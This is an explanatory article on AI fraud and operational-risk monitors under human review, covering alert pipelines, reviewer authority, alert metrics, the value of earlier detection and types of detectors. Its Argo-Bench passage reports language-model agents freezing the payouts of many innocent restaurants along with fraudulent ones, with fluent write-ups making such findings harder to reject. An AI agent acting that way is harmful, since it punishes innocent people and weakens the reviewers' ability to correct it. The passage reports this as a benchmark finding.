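# Using AI to Monitor for Fraud and Operational Risk While a Person Keeps the Final Decision

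## What an AI monitor does and what the person decides

An AI monitor watches another system and raises an alert when something looks like fraud or a failure. Banks use monitors to check payments and customer accounts, and trading firms use them to check the orders their programs send to the market. Online platforms monitor purchases and posts, and public agencies monitor benefit claims. Monitors can also watch computer services or other AIs. An alert goes to a reviewer, a person who examines the case and decides on it. The organisation will usually say that this person keeps the final decision.

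Final authority is the power to decide the outcome of a case, including by overruling the monitor. Some reviewers have this power in practice, while others have only nominal authority because they lack the time, the information or the standing to disagree, and no outcome changes because of them. Knowing exactly at what stage of a case the reviewer gets involved helps distinguish real authority from nominal authority.

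### One payment, from event to recorded outcome

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent. The average loss per fraud is €1,000, so fraud losses total €200,000 a day. Each reviewer spends six minutes on an alert and reviews for six hours a shift, which allows 60 alerts a shift.

Suppose a thief who has a customer's password orders a transfer of €1,000 to an account the customer has never paid before. The monitor gives the transfer a score that rises with the likelihood of fraud, based on details such as the amount, the payee and the device. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, describe the usual sequence in retail banks, where business and fraud rules then determine what the bank does with a payment, given its score and kind. A payment that scores above a set threshold becomes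 an alert. The bank may also put a hold on it, which stops the payment until someone decides or a time limit passes. Its other tools include a hard block, which the user cannot override, and a soft warning, which the user can dismiss.

The customer is often the first to hear of the alert, in a message asking whether the payment is genuine. This customer is in a meeting and does not answer, so the alert goes to a reviewer. The information the reviewer sees depends on the business. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied an online merchant whose analysts see the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the card's history and the model's score. They can approve the purchase, reject it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may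 contact the customer. Escalation leads to the right decision far more often but takes much longer.

An alert can also expire, which means it reaches its time limit before anyone has reviewed it and ends without a decision. Banks drop alerts that their teams have no time to review, or move them to a backlog. Shen and Kurshan put the dropped alerts at well over 30% of capacity in periods when the threshold is too low.

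Suppose the reviewer gets to this transfer in time and refuses it. The bank records the outcome, which then becomes training data. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a card-fraud system in which one of two models learns only from recent alerts that investigators have answered. Training can therefore build a reviewer's mistake into the monitor.

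The record is also incomplete. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that a purchase can only turn out to be fraudulent if nobody declined it. When the reviewer refuses the €1,000 transfer and no one complains, the bank counts it as a prevented fraud based largely on the reviewer's judgment. Frauds that scored below the threshold are discovered only when a victim notices. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), real alert systems partly make up for this by sending some transactions to manual review at random, whatever their score.

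All of this applies only to payments that become alerts, and most never do. The merchant's model scored purchases from 0 to 1,000. Software approved those below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refused those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts saw the purchases in between, plus some that separate rules picked out. Leitão and colleagues give 5% as an example of the share that people see in fraud detection for online merchants. So when an organisation says that a person decides, it normally means that a person decides on alerts. Whoever set the thresholds effectively decides the rest, which matters when judging the reviewers.

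### The same sequence in other kinds of operational risk

Fraud is a type of operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A thief with a stolen password is an external event, while a server with the wrong software on it is a failed system, or a failed process if someone should have checked it. The steps from event to outcome are the same in these cases, but the item under review and the time available vary a lot.

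In money laundering, the case is usually a customer rather than a payment. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the Singaporean bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The system summarises months of account activity over windows of 7 to 180 days. It scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. The analysts confirm or clear each customer they investigate, and their findings go back into the training data. A US bank that suspected a crime would also have to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

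A faulty trading program leaves much less time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and an old, defective routine on the eighth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an internal system began sending e-mails about the error at about 8:01, and staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. Senior employees saw the positions pile up on a monitoring screen that generated no automated alerts, did not display the limits, and was not linked to any way of stopping the orders. One attempted repair made things worse because technicians removed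 the new code from the seven servers that were working. Knight took about 45 minutes to halt the orders and lost more than $460 million. In terms of the sequence, Knight had the event and plenty of signals, but no alert and no prepared decision for a person to take.

Suppose the invented bank updates its login page and customers start to get error messages. A monitor compares the error count with the usual level and pages the engineer on duty, who decides whether to withdraw the update or wait. The incident log then records the cause. Teams that watch for cyberattacks work in much the same way, and one of their measures is the share of alerts on which no analyst gives a decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) calls this the uninvestigated rate.

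### Approving, stopping and reviewing afterwards

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It considers oversight most consequential while the person can still step in before an output takes effect. Oversight in this sense can involve three different jobs.

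A person who approves actions in advance has the strongest form of final authority, because nothing happens until they agree. At OCBC, for example, an analyst must review every flagged customer before the bank acts against the account. Requiring approval first causes delays, including for legitimate customers.

Where the person can only stop an action, the system goes ahead unless someone objects within a time limit. The person has final authority only until that limit expires, and only if the stop works and they know when to use it. Knight's employees could presumably have disconnected the router at any moment, and no rule obliged them to keep trading. But the SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. I think the employees' authority therefore had no practical effect for most of the 45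 minutes.

Review afterwards begins once the action has taken effect. On large online platforms in the EU, for example, software may take down a post, and the law requires "appropriately qualified staff" only later, when the user complains. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, asks whether the mere presence of a person at that stage creates accountability or is largely symbolic. Final authority in this role is the power to reverse the result, compensate the person affected and correct the system. That power helps a great deal when a post was deleted or a payment wrongly refused, but little when a fraudulent transfer went through, because money mules move the funds on quickly, often across borders.

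A hold can fall under either of the first two roles, and the reviewer's screen does not show which, since it has the same buttons in both cases. If the bank releases the €1,000 transfer when the hold expires, the reviewer can only stop it. If the bank refuses the transfer when the hold expires, the payment needs the reviewer's approval. The difference hardly matters when the queue is short, but when it is long, more holds expire than reviewers get to, so the bank's expiry rule determines most of the outcomes.

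The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming that operators can override a system just because the procedure allows it. Even well-placed reviewers may feel unqualified to challenge the system, or fear the consequences if they overrule it and it later proves right. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An organisation can look for these problems with a seeded test, a case with a known answer that it places in the queue to see whether reviewers get it right.

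### Counting right and wrong alerts

Four measures describe how well a monitor separates bad cases from good ones, and people often confuse two of them. Suppose the invented bank's monitor flags 1,500 payments in one day, and 150 of them are fraudulent. A different threshold would give different figures.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 150 | 1,350 | 1,500 |
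| Not flagged | 50 | 998,450 | 998,500 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraud or failure, here 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02%. Recall is the share of frauds that the monitor flags, 150 of 200, or 75%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real frauds, 150 of 1,500, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the monitor flags, 1,350 of 999,800, or about 0.14%.

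The false positive rate of 0.14% is misleading because it measures the share of legitimate payments that are flagged, not the share of alerts that are false, which is 90% in this example. Legitimate payments outnumber frauds by about 5,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more alerts than there are frauds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the bank would flag 9,998 legitimate payments a day, and with the same 150 frauds caught, precision would fall to about 1.5%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify about 99.98% of payments correctly.

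As a result, reviewers see long runs of false alerts. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows when people receive many alerts and most are false. Some teams face a much higher share of false alerts than the invented bank. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts involved a real attack.

Published figures need the same care, because precision depends on the mix of cases in the test. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, because the merchant's software had already dealt with the easy cases. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.816, but they computed both on cases that analysts had reviewed, so a mule whom nobody examined does not count as a miss. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, which supports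 the precision figure. The recall figure has no such support and may well be lower across all of the bank's customers.

### From fixed rules to learned scores to language models

The oldest monitors apply fixed rules, such as an alert for any customer who pays more than a set number of new payees within a set number of days. These rules are easy to understand, but a fraudster who works out the limit can stay under it. Since the 1990s, banks have added learned scores, produced by programs that learn from past cases how hundreds of details combine to indicate fraud. At OCBC, the change from rules to a learned score raised the share of alerts that were confirmed from 61% to 89%, while the monthly number of alerts grew from 211 to 302. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates that, for a hypothetical volume of transactions, rules would produce about 533,000 alerts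 a day and a learned model about 255. The model flags the most likely cases but misses most of the laundering. Language models later took on work that follows an alert. OCBC uses one to write a short explanation of a score from the ten details that most influenced it. Newer systems include investigation agents, which *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines as agents that gather evidence on a case and return a verdict with a written rationale. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents that trace stolen or laundered funds through successive blockchain transfers.

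With such an agent in place, the reviewer starts from an argument about the payment instead of the payment itself, and may have to decide whether the evidence is complete as well as whether the conclusion is right. Financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection (The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026), but there is little public evidence of how they perform in daily operation. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None gave clean figures for the time or cost of a single decision, or showed whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. An organisation that wants to accept some verdicts automatically and send the rest to a person most needs to know how well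 confidence matches accuracy.

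## Working out what earlier detection is worth

A monitor is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. The total an organisation loses to fraud is a poor guide to this, because an alert can only save money that has not yet gone, and only if somebody responds to it. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers and subtracts two:

> value per year = incidents per year × share detected × loss avoided by acting sooner × chance that someone acts − cost of the system − cost of false alarms

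At the invented bank, 200 frauds a day make 73,000 a year, and the monitor flags 75% of them, or 54,750. If the bank refuses a payment before settlement, the point at which the money reaches the other account, it avoids the whole €1,000 loss. The monitor would prevent €54.75 million of losses a year if reviewers acted correctly and in time on every real fraud it flagged. Each ten-point fall in the probability that they do so would cost the bank about €5.5 million a year.

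But the system also raises 1,350 false alarms a day, or about 493,000 a year. Even if the software were free and the reviewers made no mistakes, the bank would lose money if false alarms cost it more than €111 each on average. Six minutes of a reviewer's time costs only a few euros, so most of the uncertainty is about how much the bank harms customers by delaying their genuine payments, and some of them will take their business elsewhere.

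The share detected should include only frauds that the organisation would otherwise have missed or found later. Suppose the bank's old rules already stop 120 of the 200 daily frauds, and the new monitor stops those and 30 more. The gain is then €30,000 a day. Counting all 150 frauds would overstate it fivefold.

The chance that someone acts on a warning is easy to leave out because it depends on staff and procedures, not the software. *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, describes a lawsuit alleging that employees of the US bank PNC missed warning signs of a $390,000 scam during two transactions on consecutive days. If the allegation is right, a better detector might not have helped, because the signs were already in front of people who could have stopped the second transaction. At Knight Capital, the chance that someone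 would act was close to zero because the warning e-mails went largely unread.

That leaves the loss avoided by acting sooner, which depends on how a loss grows with time.

### Losses that grow by the month

Suppose an employee adds a fictitious colleague to the payroll and collects €8,000 a month. The fraud costs €96,000 if the employer finds it after twelve months and €32,000 after four, so finding it eight months earlier saves €64,000. Because the loss grows at a steady rate, leaving an alert for two days until a reviewer is free costs only about €500, so there is plenty of time to investigate before accusing anyone.

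Whether a monitor pays for itself depends partly on how often such frauds occur. If an employer suffers one every four years, its monitor detects 60% of them, and its managers act on 80% of those alerts, the employer gains 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 × €64,000, or €7,680 a year before costs. A system priced at €10,000 a year would lose money. A group with ten times as many incidents would gain €76,800 a year, possibly from much the same software.

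Real cases fit the straight line fairly well. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about occupational fraud, which people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median case lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. For payroll fraud, the medians were 13 months and $63,000. The table below gives the median loss for cases of different lengths, and its last column divides that loss by the midpoint of each range.

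| Duration before detection | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 | $14,700 |

The monthly loss stays between about $8,000 and $15,000 over five years, and ACFE's overall figure is $9,400. But each row covers different frauds, so the table doesn't show how a single fraud grows. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $20,700 a month, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $6,300 a month. Stopping an executive early would therefore save more than an estimate based on the table. The monthly figures are also averages over the life of a fraud. If thieves steal more as time passes,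 earlier detection prevents the months with the largest losses.

How much a monitor would save depends on a fraud's monthly losses as well as its duration. Expense fraud lasted a median of 18 months but cost $1,900 a month, so halving its duration would save about $17,000. Corruption lasted 12 months at $12,500 a month, so halving its duration would save $75,000.

A few cases also account for most of the money. ACFE's average loss was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, and one case in five cost at least $1 million. A monitor that finds many small frauds but misses the rare large ones can have good recall and still save little money. An organisation should therefore estimate the share of money at risk that its monitor would catch, as well as the share of cases.

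Earlier detection mostly saves money the thief has not yet taken. In ACFE's cases, 56% of the victim organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything.

### Losses that are complete within minutes

An instant payment has a very different curve. Brazil's Pix, which the country's central bank runs, settles transfers in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. A victim can ask for the money back through the MED (*Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, or special return mechanism). The victim's bank reports the fraud to the receiving bank, which blocks whatever money is left in the recipient's account and returns that money if it accepts the complaint.

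Usually little money is left to recover. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a simulation of Pix fraud, analyses the central bank's published data for 2025. Banks returned 8.96% of the value in accepted complaints. Another 52.3% was unrecoverable because the account had no balance, and 29.8% remained unreturned after partial returns. These percentages cover only accepted complaints, which were about one in five of the transactions that customers contested. They also exclude money that receiving banks returned under a separate procedure, in which they freeze a suspicious credit on their own initiative.

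Banco Central do Brasil's October training slides, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), give a similar figure, with an average recovery of 9.3% of contested value that year. The slides attribute the low recovery to the design of the procedure, which blocked only the first receiving account while fraudsters quickly spread the money across other accounts.

One case from the central bank's training material, which Zeimarani and colleagues transcribed, shows how quickly this happens. Five victims paid four money mules, who forwarded the money to a single collecting account two to four minutes after receiving it. From there it went to about twenty more accounts. R$863,000 passed through four transfers in under five hours. Notifying another bank takes one to three minutes by itself, so even a victim who complained immediately would have had little chance of getting the first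 block in place in time.

At the invented bank, stopping a €1,000 fraud before settlement saves €1,000, while discovering it afterwards saves about €90 at Brazil's 2025 recovery rate. For the 150 frauds that the monitor flags each day, the totals are €150,000 and €13,500. The second figure may be somewhat low, because the Brazilian rate reflects complaints from victims, who often take hours or days to notice. If the monitor alerted the receiving bank seconds after settlement, the bank might recover more, but mules need only a few minutes to move the money.

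Brazil has since introduced rules to improve recovery. They became mandatory in February 2026, and the returned share rose to 14.2% for February to April. It is unclear how much of the rise the rules caused. Banks could adopt the new procedures at their own pace until 10 May, so these months include both old and new procedures. The cases also changed. Compared with the 2025 monthly average, accepted complaints fell by 11% and full returns by 32%, while the average full return rose from R$604 to R$1,574. A few larger recoveries could account for much of the improvement.

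Tracing money beyond the first account came later. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026), a set of slides for an industry meeting, scheduled it for 11 May. The recovery data that Zeimarani and colleagues used end in April, so they don't include any results from tracing. Even with 14.2% recovered, a victim who lost €1,000 would still be €858 short.

Most of the value of monitoring instant payments therefore comes from acting before settlement. A Pix bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night, after which the payment goes through unless the bank has refused it. The chance that someone acts is the chance that a reviewer reaches the alert and judges it correctly within that time. The payroll reviewer, by contrast, could take a week to decide, and the delay would cost less than €2,000.

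Operational failures can follow either curve. A fee that a bank mistakenly charges every month resembles the payroll fraud, whereas Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute.

### How long banks take to discover losses

For slow losses, the time a monitor can save depends on how long discovery takes without it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues measured this in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, using over 700,000 loss events at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. Based on dates the banks reported, it took an average of 251 days to discover an event and another 184 days for the loss to enter the accounts.

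| Type of event | Average days to discovery | Further days to booking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 |
| Transactions and process management | 254 | 143 |
| Employment disputes and injuries | 165 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 |

Internal fraud takes more than twice as long to discover as external fraud, which Aldasoro and colleagues attribute to insiders hiding what they did. Halving the 299 days for a fraud like the payroll example would save about €39,000. Improper business practices, such as aggressive selling, take the longest to discover, but a transaction monitor may not help much with them because the individual sales can look normal and the dispute is over whether the bank should have made them.

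The external fraud figure isn't useful for instant payments because the data include only losses of at least €20,000, and a typical fraud at the invented bank is €1,000. For the same reason, the 117 days are unsuitable for calculations about small card or transfer frauds.

The averages probably understate the real delay, because a loss that nobody has discovered yet has no discovery date. The data also end in 2017, and banks' monitors have changed a good deal since then, though not necessarily enough to keep up. ORX, the consortium of financial institutions that collects these data, later noted a rise in external fraud events. According to ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*, the regions where events increased also reported taking longer to detect them.

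Discovery times also varied widely by region, from 146 days in North America to 403 in Western Europe and 486 in Eastern Europe. To estimate what a monitor could save, a bank should therefore start with the occurrence and discovery dates in its own loss records, separately for each kind of event, and use the international averages only where it has too few cases.

### Why lower losses do not prove that monitoring works

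In ACFE's figures, organisations that had "proactive data monitoring/analysis" when the fraud occurred lost a median of $70,000 and found the fraud after 9 months. Those without it lost $150,000 and took 16 months. The difference of seven months and $80,000 may not be what a monitor saves, so putting it straight into the formula could be misleading.

But organisations that monitor their data are also likely to have stronger auditing and more attentive managers, which could explain why their frauds are shorter. All 18 controls that ACFE studied were associated with lower losses. A code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, nearly the same as the 53% for data monitoring, although a code is unlikely to detect an employee who ignores it. Employee support programmes were associated with a 36% lower loss but no difference in duration. These programmes might prevent some frauds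 by helping people in financial trouble, but the overall pattern suggests that many of the controls are partly signs of a well-run organisation.

In ACFE's data, 58% of organisations with at least 100 employees used data monitoring, compared with 17% of smaller ones. However, median losses varied only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the size groups, so size probably explains little of the gap in losses between organisations with and without monitoring. The effects of other controls are harder to separate, because organisations tend to have several at once and ACFE compared them one at a time.

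The way frauds came to light is a stronger reason for doubt. Automated monitoring was the first to detect only 3% of the cases, while tips accounted for 43%. About half of the organisations had data monitoring, so even in those organisations it can have been the first to detect only around 6% of cases. Catching 6% of frauds sooner cannot cut the median loss by half. Monitoring may help indirectly, by deterring employees or by giving auditors and managers the analysis that leads them to a fraud, which ACFE would then count under internal audit or management review. Those effects could be real, but a buyer does not get them from alerts alone.

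The choice of cases also makes the comparison less reliable. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. If a monitor stops many frauds while they are small, few of those will be an examiner's largest case, and the comparison will understate the benefit. If it uncovers big, old frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, those cases will raise the reported losses of the organisations that monitor. Frauds that nobody found are missing from both groups. It is hard to tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the benefit overall.

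Frauds first caught by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, against twelve for those first caught through tips. Monitoring may have sped up detection, or it may just be better at finding the kinds of fraud that come to light quickly anyway. I would treat the difference in ACFE's figures as an optimistic assumption and test whether the business case still holds with a third of it.

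### Measuring the gain directly

A more reliable estimate comes from comparing similar cases with and without the monitor. The cheapest way is to run the monitor silently for some months. The organisation records when each alert would have been raised, without showing it to anyone, and later compares those times with the dates on which existing controls found the same frauds. The difference is the time the monitor could have saved for each kind of fraud. A silent run cannot show whether reviewers would have acted on the alerts, and it needs a limit, since few organisations could justify letting a large theft continue for the sake of the test.

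A trial that includes the reviewers has to switch the alerts on for some customers or branches before others, preferably at random. At the invented bank, each half of the customers would face about 3,000 attempted frauds a month. If the new monitor cut the number that succeed by a tenth from that level, the difference of 300 would be about four times the usual chance variation, so a month might be enough. But fraud gangs attack in waves, which makes the real variation larger. They may also move to the half without alerts, and the trial would then overstate how many frauds the monitor prevents.

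With long-running frauds, the monitored group will look worse at first because it discovers more of them. A fair comparison has to continue until the other group has had time to find its frauds too, which means well over a year at the durations ACFE reports. The employer with one payroll fraud every four years has too few cases to run such a trial alone, so it has to rely on evidence from others.

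Evidence from live use often falls short of this standard. OCBC's change from rules to a learned score is among the better examples. Confirmed money mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, based on the alert numbers and confirmation rates that Zhang and colleagues reported and assuming that analysts reviewed every alert. That is a substantial gain, but the number of mules may have changed between the two periods compared, and the figures do not show how much money the change saved the bank's customers.

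The most important figure for Pix, the value of fraud that banks prevent before settlement, is missing. Zeimarani and colleagues did not find it in the central bank documents they had collected or in a 2026 survey by Febraban, Brazil's banking federation. Their simulation can compare ways of handling alerts, but they warn that its absolute loss levels are optimistic. The central bank is developing a machine-learning indicator of the probability of fraud in a Pix payment, with work planned to run into 2027. If it introduces the indicator at some banks before others, it could measure the indicator's effect by comparing them, which it could not do for the changes of early 2026 because those were simultaneous.

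Industry surveys can't replace trials for measuring what earlier detection is worth. In a survey that PYMNTS produced with the payments company Block, 61% of US financial institutions reported using machine learning or AI against fraud, and 68% had raised their fraud-detection budgets. This suggests that banks expect a benefit, but it doesn't show whether they have measured one. A supplier's claim to catch more fraud also means little unless its system and the one it is compared with raised the same number of alerts on the same payments, because any monitor catches more fraud if it flags more customers. A buyer can ask the supplier to run that comparison on the buyer's own past cases and to report the losses that staff could still have prevented when each alert arrived.

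## Choosing and training the detector

When a supplier compares detectors on past cases, the results favour whichever detector suits the frauds in those cases, so a buyer needs to know what each type of detector can find. Most large organisations use several types together.

| Detector | What it reads | What it produces | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A few fields of a payment or account | Yes or no, with the reason | Known fraud |
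| Supervised score | Hundreds of details per payment, plus past outcomes | A likelihood of fraud | Known fraud and close variants |
| Anomaly detection | The same details, without outcomes | A degree of unusualness | New fraud and unfamiliar faults, with many false alerts |
| Network analysis | Transfers between accounts | Suspicious groups, or inputs for a score | Mule rings and laundering |
| Change detection | One measure over time | An alarm that its level has moved | System faults and waves of fraud |
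| Language model | The records and text of a case | A risk level or a finding | New or ambiguous fraud, in small numbers |

### Rules and learned scores

A fixed rule needs no training examples, so a bank can have one in place the same day it discovers a scheme. But a rule catches only what its author thought of, and fraudsters can learn to stay just below its limit.

Learned scores for payment fraud usually come from boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payee is new and whether the amount exceeds €500, and each path through it ends in a small adjustment to the score. Training starts with one tree, adds a second fitted to the differences between the first tree's scores and the recorded outcomes, and repeats this many times, with each new tree fitted to the errors that remain. The final score is the sum of all the adjustments. According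 to *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), these models are common in industry because they handle large volumes of payments quickly and perform well.

The weakness of these models is that they score each payment from a single row of figures. Ten transfers in five minutes look like ten ordinary transfers unless somebody has added a column that counts recent transfers. The models also depend on recorded outcomes, so a kind of fraud that nobody has labelled may get a low score.

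### Finding fraud without past examples

Anomaly detection doesn't need labels because it looks for cases that differ from the rest. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate each case from all the others. Unusual cases take fewer splits and get higher scores.

Unusual behaviour is often innocent, though. *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, simulated a year of payments for 1.8 million accounts and added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Researchers trained boosted trees on seven of the types and compared them with an isolation forest, which looks for unusual accounts. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest risk scores. The trees found 48% of the illicit accounts in the seven types they had trained on and 31% in the other three.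 The isolation forest found 8% and 5%. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would have found about 1% of the illicit ones, so the isolation forest beat chance. But only about 1% of accounts were illicit, and 92% to 95% of its alerts were false.

The 31% may be too high for fraud that is really new. One of the three "new" types moved money through the same network shape as a type in the training data, and all of its listed warning signs also appeared in that data. Even so, detectors trained on labels from old schemes did far better on new ones than detectors trained without labels. A bank that launches a new product may have no confirmed cases and so have to start with anomaly detection, but it should expect to replace it as cases come in.

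Some schemes are visible only in the pattern of transfers between accounts. *Tide* (Van den Beukel and Rožanec, 2026) lists several such patterns, including fan-in, where many accounts pay one, and cycles, where money returns to its starting point. In the Pix case described earlier, a victim's payment to a mule could look like any transfer to a new payee, but four accounts forwarding money to the same fifth account within minutes is much harder to explain innocently. Network analysis treats accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them, and calculates figures such as how many first-time senders paid an account in the past hour and how long the money stayed. Boosted trees can use these figures as extra columns. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) argues that this approach can match or beat neural networks that learn directly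 from the network, most of which do not yet scale to practical use.

Network analysis fails when most of the network is hidden. A single bank sees only the transfers that touch its own customers. In Project Hertha, adding data from the whole payment system doubled detection accuracy for some schemes that spread across many banks. The added data were much less useful against schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash.

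### Language models that read records

A language model can read a customer's recent payments as a sequence, without anyone deciding beforehand which summaries to calculate. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. They published the results only as percentage-point differences from a boosted-tree model.

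| System | Precision | Recall | Recall by value | Recall in a sudden burst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees, regularly retrained | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | +9.2 |
| Language model, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 | not reported |
| Language model with recent history | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | +38.4 |
| The same, with verified rules added | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | +41.7 |

The language model did far worse than the trees when it was given one payment at a time. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) found the same weakness on other fraud data, but results improved when the model was also given similar past cases. In Tan and colleagues' test, recent history helped most during the burst, a coordinated attack of 206 small frauds in one week. The language model detected the attack without labelled examples of it. It still missed more fraud by value than the trees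 did until the researchers added rules based on earlier mistakes.

The precision figures would not hold in daily operation, because the sample kept every fraud but only some of the legitimate payments. The language model is also slow, averaging about 1.4 seconds per payment against less than a tenth of a second for the trees. Tan and colleagues intend it only for payments that a faster model flags as risky or ambiguous. They also report that newer models from the same companies did worse on this test, so a bank should repeat its own tests before it accepts an upgrade.

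Language-model agents can also search company records for fraud, but when they fail, it is typically because they stop investigating too early. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a food delivery platform where some restaurants colluded with regular customers on refunds. In one task, 98 restaurants had an odd refund pattern. Careless kitchens and loyal customers explained the pattern at 72 of them, and the other 26 were fraudulent. Claude Opus 5.5 separated the two groups at its highest reasoning setting, but one setting lower it froze the payouts of all 98. In 11 of 16 runs of the full search by the two leading models, the agent froze the payouts of between 50 and 71 innocent restaurants along with those of the guilty ones. A fluent write-up could also make such a finding harder for a reviewer to reject.

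### Detecting a small rise in payment failures

For a system fault, the evidence is usually in a total and not in any single payment. Suppose that payment failures at the invented bank average 50 a minute, and that a faulty update raises the average to 60. An alarm at more than 80 failures a minute would rarely go off, because each minute is only slightly worse than normal. The cumulative-sum rule adds up the small excesses:

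> S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 55), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds 40

Here x(t) is the number of failures in minute t. In a normal minute the sum falls by about 5, and it cannot go below zero, so a quiet night does not build up credit against a bad morning. After the update it rises by about 5 a minute. The value 55 lies midway between the old and new averages, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives as the choice that detects a rise of this size fastest for a given rate of false alarms. A typical run after the update might look like this:

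| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 62 | 54 | 63 | 58 | 61 | 66 | 57 | 59 | 62 |
| S(t) | 7 | 6 | 14 | 17 | 23 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 47 |

The alarm comes in the ninth minute, although no single minute had more than 66 failures. A fair comparison of rules must also include false alarms. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021), which applies a cumulative-sum rule to sunspot counts, describes the usual method of fixing the average time between false alarms and then detecting real changes as quickly as possible. The figures below assume that failures occur independently, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

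| Alarm rule | Average time to detect the rise | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cumulative sum above 40 | 9 minutes | 7 days |
| More than 80 failures in a minute | 3 hours | 20 days |
| 80 or more | 2.1 hours | 12 days |
| 79 or more | 93 minutes | 7 days |

The fixed limit of 80 therefore raises fewer false alarms, which accounts for part of its slowness. With the limit at 79, both rules raise a false alarm about once a week, and the cumulative sum is still ten times faster. About 90 extra payments fail before the cumulative sum raises an alarm, compared with about 930 under the fixed limit. This advantage applies to small, lasting rises. If failures jumped to 100 a minute, either rule would normally raise an alarm within about two minutes.

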